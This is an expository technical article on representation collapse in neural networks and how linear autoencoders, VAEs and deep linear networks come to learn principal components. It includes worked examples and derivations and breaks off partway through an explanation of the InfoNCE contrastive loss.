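# Representation collapse and principal components in neural networks

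## Representations, principal components and the kinds of collapse

Representation collapse is the tendency of a neural network, during training, to represent its inputs with fewer independent numbers than it has available. A network with 128 numbers for each image may vary only some of them independently or, in the worst case, produce the same 128 numbers for every image. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. In networks simple enough to solve mathematically, the few directions that remain after training are the leading principal components of some matrix computed from the data. How far this holds for large nonlinear networks is a harder question that researchers have only partly answered.

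A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for one input is its representation of that input, and each number in the list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), like most work in the field, treats this list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Many inputs give a cloud of points, and most claims about collapse are about the shape of that cloud.

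### The covariance matrix

Suppose a layer has four units and receives eight inputs. The first unit always outputs 2 or −2, the second 1 or −1, the third 0.5 or −0.5 and the fourth always 0, and each input produces a different combination of signs. The cloud then consists of the eight corners of a box that is 4 long, 2 wide and 1 deep. The box takes up only three of the space's four dimensions.

The covariance matrix summarises such a cloud. For $N$ representations $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$ it is

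$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top .$$

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one unit, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two units vary together. Here the diagonal entries are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, and all other entries are zero. Without subtracting the mean, a cloud of points far from the origin would appear to have a very large variance along the direction from the origin to its centre.

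An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. The eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue, are the principal components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues in descending order are the spectrum. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) points out that a covariance matrix from a finite sample only estimates the true one, so its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are estimates too.

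In the box example, the eigenvectors line up with the axes of the units only because of the numbers we chose. If we replace the first two units, whose outputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a pair that outputs $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, each new unit has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so neither is a principal component. The box has turned by 45 degrees, but its shape is the same and its eigenvalues are still 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.

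Any set of data points has principal components, including the activations of an untrained network. The claim that training "finds principal components" is therefore informative only if it refers to a matrix that exists independently of the trained activations, such as the covariance of the inputs or a matrix built from pairs of altered copies of the same input. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) begins its technical material with PCA and two related methods, as the classical models of low-dimensional structure in high-dimensional data.

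### Counting the dimensions in use

The rank of the covariance matrix is its number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 3 in the example. Rank is a crude count because an eigenvalue of 0.000001 adds as much to it as an eigenvalue of 4. Two common alternatives give smaller eigenvalues less weight.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed turning the spectrum into shares that sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy:

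$$p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

The shares here are 0.762, 0.190, 0.048 and 0, the entropy is about 0.668, and the effective rank is about 1.95. The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{(4+1+0.25)^2}{4^2+1^2+0.25^2}=\frac{27.56}{17.06}\approx 1.62 .$$

Both counts equal $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. On uneven spectra the participation ratio is lower, because squaring gives more weight to the largest eigenvalue. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative figure. He also warns against reading either as a description of shape. The box has an effective rank of 1.95, but it is an elongated three-dimensional object with 76%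 of its variance along one dimension, not a flat sheet.

The same formula gives different values on different matrices, which can mislead anyone comparing published numbers. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) scores networks trained without labels by applying the entropy formula to the singular values of the embedding matrix, whose rows are the network's output vectors. For centred data, those singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the example, they are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5 : 0, and RankMe gives about 2.60, while the covariance spectrum gives 1.95. Both figures are correct because Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any nonzero matrix, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix was used.

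Measurement adds errors of its own. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows, under fairly mild assumptions, a rule like that for resistors in parallel:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac{1}{\text{inputs}}+\frac{1}{\text{neurons}}+\frac{1}{\text{true value}} .$$

With 1,000 inputs and a sample of 200 neurons, a true participation ratio of 100 would be measured as about 62. Noise has the opposite effect. If random error adds 0.5 to the variance in every direction of the box example, the eigenvalues become 4.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, and the participation ratio rises from 1.62 to 2.25. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both biases in measurements on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In those measurements, the variance that produces the noise term differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so two models'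 uncorrected dimensionality can differ just because their noise does.

### How training produces a representation

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Weight decay also pulls each weight a little towards zero at every step, so weights that don't help lower the loss gradually shrink. The coefficient that sets the strength of this pull is small. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) used 0.0001 or 0.0005 for the image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

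Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. One large family of self-supervised methods, the joint-embedding methods, learns from pairs. SimCLR, a prominent example, makes two altered copies of an image, called views, by random cropping, resizing, colour changes and blurring. The two views form a positive pair, and training pushes the network to give them similar outputs. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes how SimCLR sends the output of the main network, the encoder, through a small additional network, the projector, and applies the loss to the projector's output, which is called the embedding. The encoder's own output is called the representation, and people keep it for later tasks because it works better there than the embedding.

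A network can match all positive pairs perfectly by giving every image the same output. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by also pushing apart the embeddings of different images, which serve as negative pairs. Non-contrastive methods prevent it in other ways.

Researchers test what a representation contains by freezing the network and fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations. The probe succeeds when a flat boundary separates the activations of different categories. Garrido and colleagues treat linear probing as the default evaluation for joint-embedding methods.

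### What each kind of collapse does to the spectrum

In complete collapse, every input receives the same vector, so the cloud shrinks to a point and all eigenvalues are zero. Effective rank and participation ratio are then undefined, because both formulas divide by zero. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect either measure beforehand, because multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant leaves both unchanged, as Roy and Vetterli prove for effective rank. A box that has shrunk a thousandfold in every direction still has an effective rank of 1.95 and a participation ratio of 1.62. Detecting this failure requires measuring the total variance.

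In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ from one another but lie in or very near a subspace with fewer dimensions than the space available. Some eigenvalues are zero or close to it, and others are not. The box shows a mild case. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found a real one. They trained SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then computed the covariance matrix of the 128-dimensional embeddings of its validation images and saw a number of the eigenvalues drop to zero. The repulsion between negative pairs prevents complete collapse but still leaves some directions empty, which Jing and colleagues attribute to the choice of image alterations and to the interaction between layers.

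Neural collapse occurs in classifiers. Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers after training error had reached zero, and found that the last-layer features of each class converged to their class mean while the class means became equally distant from one another. Measured from the overall mean, the $C$ class means approach a simplex equiangular tight frame, which is a set of $C$ vectors of equal length with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. This is the widest separation possible for $C$ equally spaced vectors. Neural collapse also includes two properties of the final classification step.

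The effect on the spectrum follows in a few lines. The total covariance of the features is the sum of a within-class part, the scatter of examples around their class mean, and a between-class part, the scatter of the class means. Neural collapse sends the within-class part to zero. If the classes are equally large and the means have length one, the between-class part is, up to a rotation and some extra zeros,

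$$\frac{1}{C-1}\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The matrix in brackets leaves every vector whose entries sum to zero as it is, and sends $\mathbf 1$ itself to zero. So there are $C-1$ equal eigenvalues, and all the others vanish. A ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last layer would end with nine equal eigenvalues and 503 zeros.

For a layer of four units the cases compare as follows, with $\lambda$ standing for any positive number.

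| Representation | Eigenvalues | Rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic (equal variance in every direction) | λ, λ, λ, λ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Box example | 4, 1, 0.25, 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Severe dimensional collapse | 4, 0.01, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Neural collapse, four classes | λ, λ, λ, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Complete collapse | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

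The spectrum alone cannot establish neural collapse, because any cloud of points with equal variance in $C-1$ directions has the same spectrum. Labels are needed to check that the within-class variance has gone. A low number of dimensions is not a fault in itself. The ten-class classifier has kept the nine dimensions it needs to hold ten classes equally far apart, whereas an embedding meant to serve many unknown later tasks may have lost something they require. "Model collapse" is a separate subject. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reserves the term for the degradation of generative models in feedback loops with their own output.

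### Three claims under the name of alignment

The phrase "aligns with the principal components" is used to mean three different things, and a network can satisfy one without satisfying the others. Suppose the box is now the input data, so the covariance is that of the inputs, and the network must pass the data through a layer of two units.

The weakest claim is that the network keeps only the leading subspace, here the plane of the two largest eigenvalues, which holds 95% of the variance. Linear autoencoders do this. They are networks without nonlinearities that are trained to reconstruct their input after passing it through a narrow layer, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the standard result that they recover the same optimal subspace as PCA. The result doesn't determine which direction each unit represents. Two units that output $x_1$ and $x_2$ span the same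 plane as two that output $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and allow equally good reconstruction. *PCAE* (2026) describes the corresponding choice in PCA, where one can solve for the components one after another, in ranked order, or for the whole subspace in a single optimisation.

A claim about order concerns time: the network learns the direction with eigenvalue 4 first, then the direction with eigenvalue 1, then the one with 0.25. Jing and colleagues come close to this in a two-layer linear model, where each singular value of the weights grows at a rate proportional to its own size and the smallest ones lag far behind. A network with enough units could learn in this order and end up with every direction, so that early on it looks low-dimensional and later it does not. Another network could acquire both leading directions at the same moment, and would keep the leading subspace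 without any order. (Jing and colleagues use "alignment" in yet another sense, for the matching of singular vectors between neighbouring weight matrices.)

The claim that individual units line up with the eigenvectors, one unit per component, sounds the strongest, but it does not imply the weaker claims. Two units that output $x_1$ and $x_3$ line up perfectly but miss the direction of second-largest variance. There is also reason to doubt that units line up by default. In a linear autoencoder, rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises. The aligned and mixed arrangements therefore have the same training loss, and something else, such as a nonlinearity or an explicit ordering of the units, would have to produce the alignment.

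The differences matter for interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's activations what it is computing. If training reliably picks certain directions, researchers know where to look. If units lined up with components, they could inspect neurons one at a time. If the network keeps only a subspace, they have to compute the directions and may still not know which direction in the subspace carries a given concept. One reason Chun and colleagues give for tracking dimensionality from layer to layer is that linear probes on the intermediate layers of language models can reliably separate harmful from harmless content. Such a probe can use only the information its layer has kept. In the four-unit example, no probe can recover anything from the fourth direction, and a researcher who examines only the first component captures 76% of the variance but may miss the content of interest.

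## Why linear networks learn principal components

The oldest result in this area concerns a single artificial neuron that receives a list of numbers $x$ and outputs the weighted sum $y=w^\top x$. Under Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in the brain, each weight grows in proportion to the product of its own input and the neuron's output, so one step adds $\eta yx$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The rule puts no limit on the size of the weights. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, analysed a version that constrains this growth and showed that the neuron tends to extract the principal component of its inputs.

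The constraint, as the wiki entry EyeWire's *Oja's rule* explains, amounts to rescaling $w$ to a fixed length after each step and ignoring terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers. With length one, this leaves

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(yx-y^2w).$$

For centred inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the average step is proportional to $\Sigma w-(w^\top\Sigma w)\,w$. If there are two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, the weights change at the rates $(4-q)w_1$ and $(1-q)w_2$, where $q=w^\top\Sigma w$. Because the variances differ by 3, the ratio $w_2/w_1$ shrinks like $e^{-3t}$ whatever the value of $q$, and the weight vector turns towards the direction with variance 4.

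Several neurons that each follow Oja's rule all converge on the same principal component, as EyeWire notes. *Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces* (Oja, 1989) generalised the model to a layer of units that learns a principal subspace of several dimensions.

### What the autoencoder's loss determines

A linear autoencoder reaches the same subspace by gradient descent on an explicit loss. An encoder matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ with $n$ entries into $p$ hidden numbers, a decoder matrix $A$ turns these back into $n$ numbers, and the loss $E$ is the average of $\|x-ABx\|^2$. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) described the whole shape of this loss.

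Its minimum takes only a few lines to find. Whatever the decoder does, the reconstruction lies in the subspace spanned by the decoder's columns. The nearest point of that subspace to $x$ is its orthogonal projection $Px$, so the best encoder for a given decoder makes $AB$ equal to $P$. The loss is then the variance outside the subspace:

$$E=\sum_i\lambda_i-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i,\qquad c_i=u_i^\top P u_i .$$

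Here $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the input covariance, and $c_i$ is the squared length of the projection of $u_i$ onto the subspace. Each $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to $p$, so the loss is smallest when $c_i=1$ for the $p$ largest eigenvalues and $c_i=0$ for the others. The subspace is then the leading principal subspace, and the remaining loss is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

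With variances 4 and 1 and one hidden unit, the subspace is a line at some angle $\theta$ to the direction of variance 4, and

$$E=5-(4\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=1+3\sin^2\theta .$$

The loss is 1 at 0 degrees, 2.5 at 45 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the slope is zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there doesn't move, although any small turn lowers the loss. A point like this, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, is called a saddle. Setting all the weights to zero gives another saddle, with a loss of 5.

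Baldi and Hornik proved that the same pattern holds for any number of inputs and hidden units, provided the eigenvalues are positive and distinct. Every flat point corresponds to a choice of at most $p$ eigenvectors, and it is a saddle unless those are the $p$ leading ones. If the network keeps a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ and discards one with a larger eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, turning the kept direction towards the discarded one by an angle $\theta$ lowers the loss by $(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\sin^2\theta$. The loss therefore has no suboptimal local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

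Training can still spend a long time near saddles. In a related paper on learning algorithms, Baldi observed that saddles with lower loss have fewer escape directions. In the example, a formula from *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives two escape directions at the saddle with loss 5 and one at the saddle with loss 4. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth also have no false minima. With more than three layers, however, some saddles have no direction of downward curvature, which makes them harder to leave.

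The minimum determines the product $AB$ but not $A$ and $B$ individually. For any invertible matrix $C$, replacing $A$ with $AC$ and $B$ with $C^{-1}B$ leaves the product, and so the loss, unchanged. Besides the rotations described earlier, $C$ can stretch and skew the hidden layer. Suppose two hidden units keep the directions of variance 4 and 1. Their activations could have those same variances and a participation ratio of 1.47, or $C$ could rescale them to equal variances and a ratio of 2. So the loss doesn't determine the eigenvalue spectrum of the hidden layer, and a measured spectrum may partly reflect the starting weights. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a rather random-looking $C$. They gave this as the main reason earlier simulations, in which the work appeared evenly spread over the hidden units, had not revealed the connection with PCA.

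### How weight decay and noise fix the axes

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, proposed a way to recover the individual principal directions from the trained weights of a linear autoencoder. This surprised Kunin and colleagues, because the freedom to choose $C$ seems to rule it out. They found in the code that the training had used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of squared weights that has the same effect as weight decay under plain gradient descent. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him, but his observation that the directions could be recovered was correct, and Kunin and colleagues proved why.

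With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the loss becomes $E+\gamma(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$, where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Stretching the hidden layer now has a cost, because it makes one matrix larger by more than it makes the other smaller. Kunin and colleagues show that at every flat point the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. For a single direction with variance $\lambda$, encoder and decoder then share one weight $w$, and the loss is $\lambda(1-w^2)^2+2\gamma w^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

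$$w^2=1-\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\quad\text{if }\lambda>\gamma,\qquad w=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With two hidden units and $\gamma=0.5$, the network multiplies the component along the direction of variance 4 by 0.875 and the component along the direction of variance 1 by 0.5. With $\gamma=2$, it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0. Weight decay alone can thus cause dimensional collapse, and it removes the directions of lowest variance first.

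Because the two directions shrink by different amounts, a singular value decomposition of the decoder separates them. This decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The axes on the output side are the decoder's left singular vectors. Kunin and colleagues checked this by training a network with nine hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The left singular vectors matched the principal directions, up to sign, only when the training penalised the encoder and the decoder separately. This penalty also changes the variances along the hidden layer's principal axes to $\lambda_i-\gamma$. The rotations described earlier still leave the loss unchanged, so training does not determine what each individual unit represents.

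Unequal penalties remove this last freedom. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each hidden unit its own penalty strength. Suppose units $i$ and $j$ hold one principal direction each, with weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ at right angles. Mixing the two units by an angle $\theta$ changes the total penalty by

$$2\sin^2\theta\,(\gamma_j-\gamma_i)\big(\|w_i\|^2-\|w_j\|^2\big).$$

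This expression is positive if the unit with the smaller penalty has the longer weight vector. The arrangement with the lowest loss therefore assigns the principal components, from largest to smallest, to the units in order of increasing penalty. When two penalties or two weight lengths are close, the expression is close to zero and gradient descent rotates the axes slowly, which fits the "eventually" in the title.

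Noise can have the same effect. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $v_j$ for each hidden coordinate. The decoder receives a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a standard normal. For each coordinate it equals $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2+v_j-\log v_j-1)$, so a very precise code, with a small $v_j$, adds a large penalty. Most VAEs give each coordinate its own variance and leave out correlations between coordinates. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) assume that designers made this choice mainly to simplify the computation, and show that it also fixes the axes.

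In a linear decoder with columns $d_1$ and $d_2$, hidden noise with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ adds $\|d_1\|^2v_1+\|d_2\|^2v_2$ to the expected reconstruction error. When the variances are small, the KL term depends on them mainly through their logarithms, so a given KL value fixes the product $v_1v_2$, written here as $K^2$. The smallest added error is then $2K\|d_1\|\,\|d_2\|$. If the columns lie along the principal directions and have lengths 2 and 1, this error is $4K$. Rotating the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees gives two columns of squared length 2.5 and an error of $5K$, although both decoders could reconstruct equally well without noise. In general, a rotation changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume they span, and the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. If the perpendicular columns had equal lengths, a rotation would not change the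 error, so principal directions with equal variance remain ambiguous.

For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues apply the argument to its linear approximation around each input. They also assume that each hidden coordinate is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores. The resulting simplification of the KL term was accurate to within 3% for more than 90% of training on all their datasets. They then measured how far trained decoders were from having perpendicular columns, with zero meaning exactly perpendicular. On dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, a VAE with a heavier KL weight scored 0.76, and the same kind of VAE with correlations allowed between coordinates scored 1.73. A plain autoencoder scored 1.62 and a random decoder 1.86. The two VAEs differ only in whether correlations are allowed, so their scores are good evidence that forbidding correlations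 pushes the columns toward being perpendicular. On MNIST, an ordinary VAE scored 1.59 and a random decoder 2.11, so the VAE's columns were clearly closer to perpendicular than the random decoder's but still far from it.

### Posterior collapse

VAEs often stop using some of their hidden coordinates. For such a coordinate, the encoder outputs nearly a standard normal distribution whatever the input, so the coordinate gives the decoder almost no information about the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse, where the posterior is the distribution of the hidden coordinates given an input. Most blamed the KL term, which rewards matching the standard normal distribution. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, used the linear case to argue for a different cause.

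Their starting point is probabilistic PCA, a statistical model that generates data as a linear function of standard normal coordinates plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Along a principal direction with variance $\lambda$, a decoder column of length $w$ gives the model a variance of $w^2+\sigma^2$. The fit is best when the two variances are equal:

$$w^2=\lambda-\sigma^2\quad\text{if }\lambda>\sigma^2,\qquad w=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

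With data variances of 4 and 1, the model uses both directions when the assumed noise variance is 0.5, but only the first when it is 2, because the noise variance then exceeds the data variance along the second. Kunin and colleagues found the same threshold for weight decay, with $\gamma$ in place of $\sigma^2$.

This calculation contains no KL term. A VAE maximises the ELBO, a lower bound on the data's likelihood, and the KL term is part of that bound. Lucas and colleagues prove that, for a linear VAE, the bound adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. When the decoder's columns are perpendicular, an encoder without correlations between latent variables can match the true posterior exactly, and the bound equals the likelihood. When the columns aren't perpendicular, a small rotation always improves the bound, so the columns at the best solution are the scaled principal components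 themselves, provided the eigenvalues differ. The collapse in the linear case is therefore caused by a fixed noise variance that is too large. If training also adjusts the noise variance, the collapsed solutions are generally saddles, which gradient descent can leave.

Lucas and colleagues then trained deep nonlinear VAEs with 200 hidden coordinates on MNIST, and with 500 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs.

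| Noise variance (fixed or starting value) | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, learned | CelebA, fixed | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% | 80.6% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% | 2.5% | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 28.8% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST results for a fixed noise variance follow the linear prediction. On CelebA, collapse rose from 2.5% to 32.7% when the noise variance fell from 1 to 0.1, which fits the prediction less well. When the variance was learned, the MNIST runs all ended with a noise variance between about 1.2 and 1.3, but the share of collapsed coordinates ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the starting variance. The linear model doesn't predict this dependence, and Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep VAEs have further local optima. Avoiding collapse didn't guarantee a good model. The MNIST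 networks with a fixed noise variance of 0.001 used every coordinate but had by far the worst ELBO, and they still did much worse than the networks trained with a variance of 1 after the researchers retuned the noise.

### Learning one direction at a time

The shape of the loss shows where training can end, but says little about the order in which a network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this order for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Their basic network multiplies an input $x$ by two matrices in turn and learns to match a target $y$. They assumed whitened inputs, which means that preprocessing has given the inputs equal variance in every direction and removed all correlations. The only statistics of the data that then affect learning are in the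 input-output correlation matrix, the average of $yx^\top$. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of modes,

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_k s_k\,u_kv_k^\top .$$

Each mode pairs an input direction $v_k$ with an output direction $u_k$, and the singular value $s_k$ measures how strongly the two go together.

Suppose that the starting weights already respect these pairs. The first matrix sends $v_k$ to a hidden direction of its own with weight $a$, and the second sends that hidden direction to $u_k$ with weight $b$. The modes then don't affect one another, and each contributes $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ to the loss. For very small steps and a suitable unit of time, gradient descent becomes

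$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the rate $2ab(s-ab)$, so the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start close to zero, this difference is tiny, and it is reasonable to set $a=b$. The strength of the mode, $m=ab$, then obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2m\,(s-m),\qquad m(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/m_0},$$

where $m_0$ is the starting strength. The curve is a sigmoid. While $m$ is small it grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, but from such a low level that almost nothing seems to happen. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The time to reach half the final strength is

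$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{m_0}-1\Big),$$

which is inversely proportional to the singular value apart from a slowly varying logarithm.

Suppose a network learns two modes with singular values 4 and 1, both starting at a strength of 0.001. The stronger mode is half learned at time 1.04, when the weaker one has reached 0.8% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at time 3.45. The loss starts at about 8.5, drops to 0.5, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero. During the plateau, the network is close to a saddle point where it uses only the stronger mode.

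This result requires depth. In a network with a single weight matrix, each mode obeys $dm/dt=s-m$, and all modes that start from zero reach the same fraction of their final strength at the same time. With two matrices, each weight learns at a rate proportional to the other, so a mode that gets ahead grows faster. The result also requires small starting weights. If both modes had started with a strength of 0.5, the weaker one would already have been half learned and there would have been no plateau. Saxe and colleagues recommend starting strengths near one, because very deep networks then train much faster. The order in which a network learns its modes therefore depends partly on its initialisation.

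The assumption that the starting weights align with the modes is convenient but unrealistic. To test how much the formula depends on it, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The learning curves followed the formula reasonably well. A network with a tanh nonlinearity, which is nearly linear for small values and saturates for large ones, also followed it reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

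When data have a tree structure, this order means that the network learns broad categories before narrower ones. Suppose a network learns the properties of a robin, a sparrow, an oak and a birch, with one input unit for each. The birds share two properties, the trees share two others, and each item has one property of its own. The modes for the shared properties have a singular value $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ times as large as that of the modes that separate robin from sparrow or oak from birch, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues developed this into an account of how people acquire concepts in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), the theory qualitatively reproduces how children gradually split broad categories into narrower ones, as well as their temporary false beliefs about items along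 the way.

### With labels, the directions depend on the targets

The directions $v_k$ are singular vectors of the input-output correlation, and they need not be principal components of the inputs. For example, whitened inputs have equal variance in every direction, so they have no leading principal component. A network trained on them still learns some directions before others, and only the targets can determine the order.

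If the inputs aren't whitened but the directions $v_k$ happen to be eigenvectors of the input covariance, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2m\,(s-\lambda m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the input variance along the direction. An autoencoder is the special case in which the targets are the inputs. Then $s=\lambda$, and the network learns the principal components in order of variance. Now let the two inputs with variances 4 and 1 have two targets, one equal to 0.1 times the high-variance input and the other equal to 3 times the low-variance input. The singular values are 0.4 and 3, so the network learns the low-variance direction first. If it has only one hidden unit and starts from small weights, it never learns the other. Baldi and Hornik's theorem covers this case too. For general targets, the best solution is the least-squares prediction projected onto the leading principal components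 of the predictions. The relevant covariance is that of the predicted outputs.

How often the two sets of directions coincide is an empirical question. Saxe and colleagues needed them to coincide to explain why training a network first as an autoencoder speeds up later training with labels. They tested this by computing the input covariance in the basis of the $v_k$ and checking whether it was diagonal. On MNIST it was approximately diagonal, and a five-layer linear network pretrained as an autoencoder learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the pretraining time. The test doesn't compare the order of the directions, so a dataset can pass it even if its most useful directions have low variance.

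### Stages in nonlinear networks

Researchers now call this pattern of long plateaus and sudden drops saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes it as a key result for deep linear networks with small starting weights, and extends the analysis to training on random subsets of the data, which is the usual practice. Extending the analysis to nonlinear networks is much harder.

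A network with tanh units and small weights behaves almost like a linear network at first, so the linear theory should describe its early training. Saxe and colleagues expect the theory to become less accurate once the activations grow. Experiments support the claim about early training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports Kalimeris and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier accounts for much of what a highly nonlinear network predicts early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later.

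The argument from small activations fails for the ReLU, a widely used nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The ReLU has a kink at zero, so it doesn't become linear however small its inputs are. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones. It analyses how a deep ReLU network with very small starting weights leaves its first saddle, where all weights are zero, and finds a bias towards low-rank weight matrices. That result covers only the start of training. The evidence for several plateaus in deep ReLU networks is experimental and comes from training with and without labels.

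A ReLU network is linear for any group of inputs that switch the same units on and off. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses this to treat such networks as combinations of linear modules, whose training dynamics it can calculate exactly. But the pattern of active units changes during training, so in general the singular values of a single matrix computed from the data beforehand don't give the order of learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of stagewise learning for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of training data. According to the paper, a proof that covers all of training in deeper nonlinear networks is an open problem.

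## Self-supervised losses as forms of principal component analysis

A linear autoencoder learns from the covariance of its inputs, and a linear network with labels learns from the correlation between inputs and targets. A joint-embedding method learns only from pairs of views, so if it finds principal components, they must be those of a matrix built from these pairs. For linear networks, researchers have derived this matrix for two widely used losses, InfoNCE and Barlow Twins.

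InfoNCE is the contrastive loss behind SimCLR. Suppose a batch contains $N$ images, and the network gives the two views of image $i$ the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Let $d_i^2=\tfrac12\|z_i-z_i'\|^2$ be the squared distance between the two views, and $d_{ij}^2=\tfrac12\|z_i-z_j\|^2$ the squared distance between images $i$ and $j$. The loss is

$$L=-\tau\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{-d_i^2/\tau}}{\epsilon\,e^{-d_i^2/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-d_{ij}^2/\tau}} .$$

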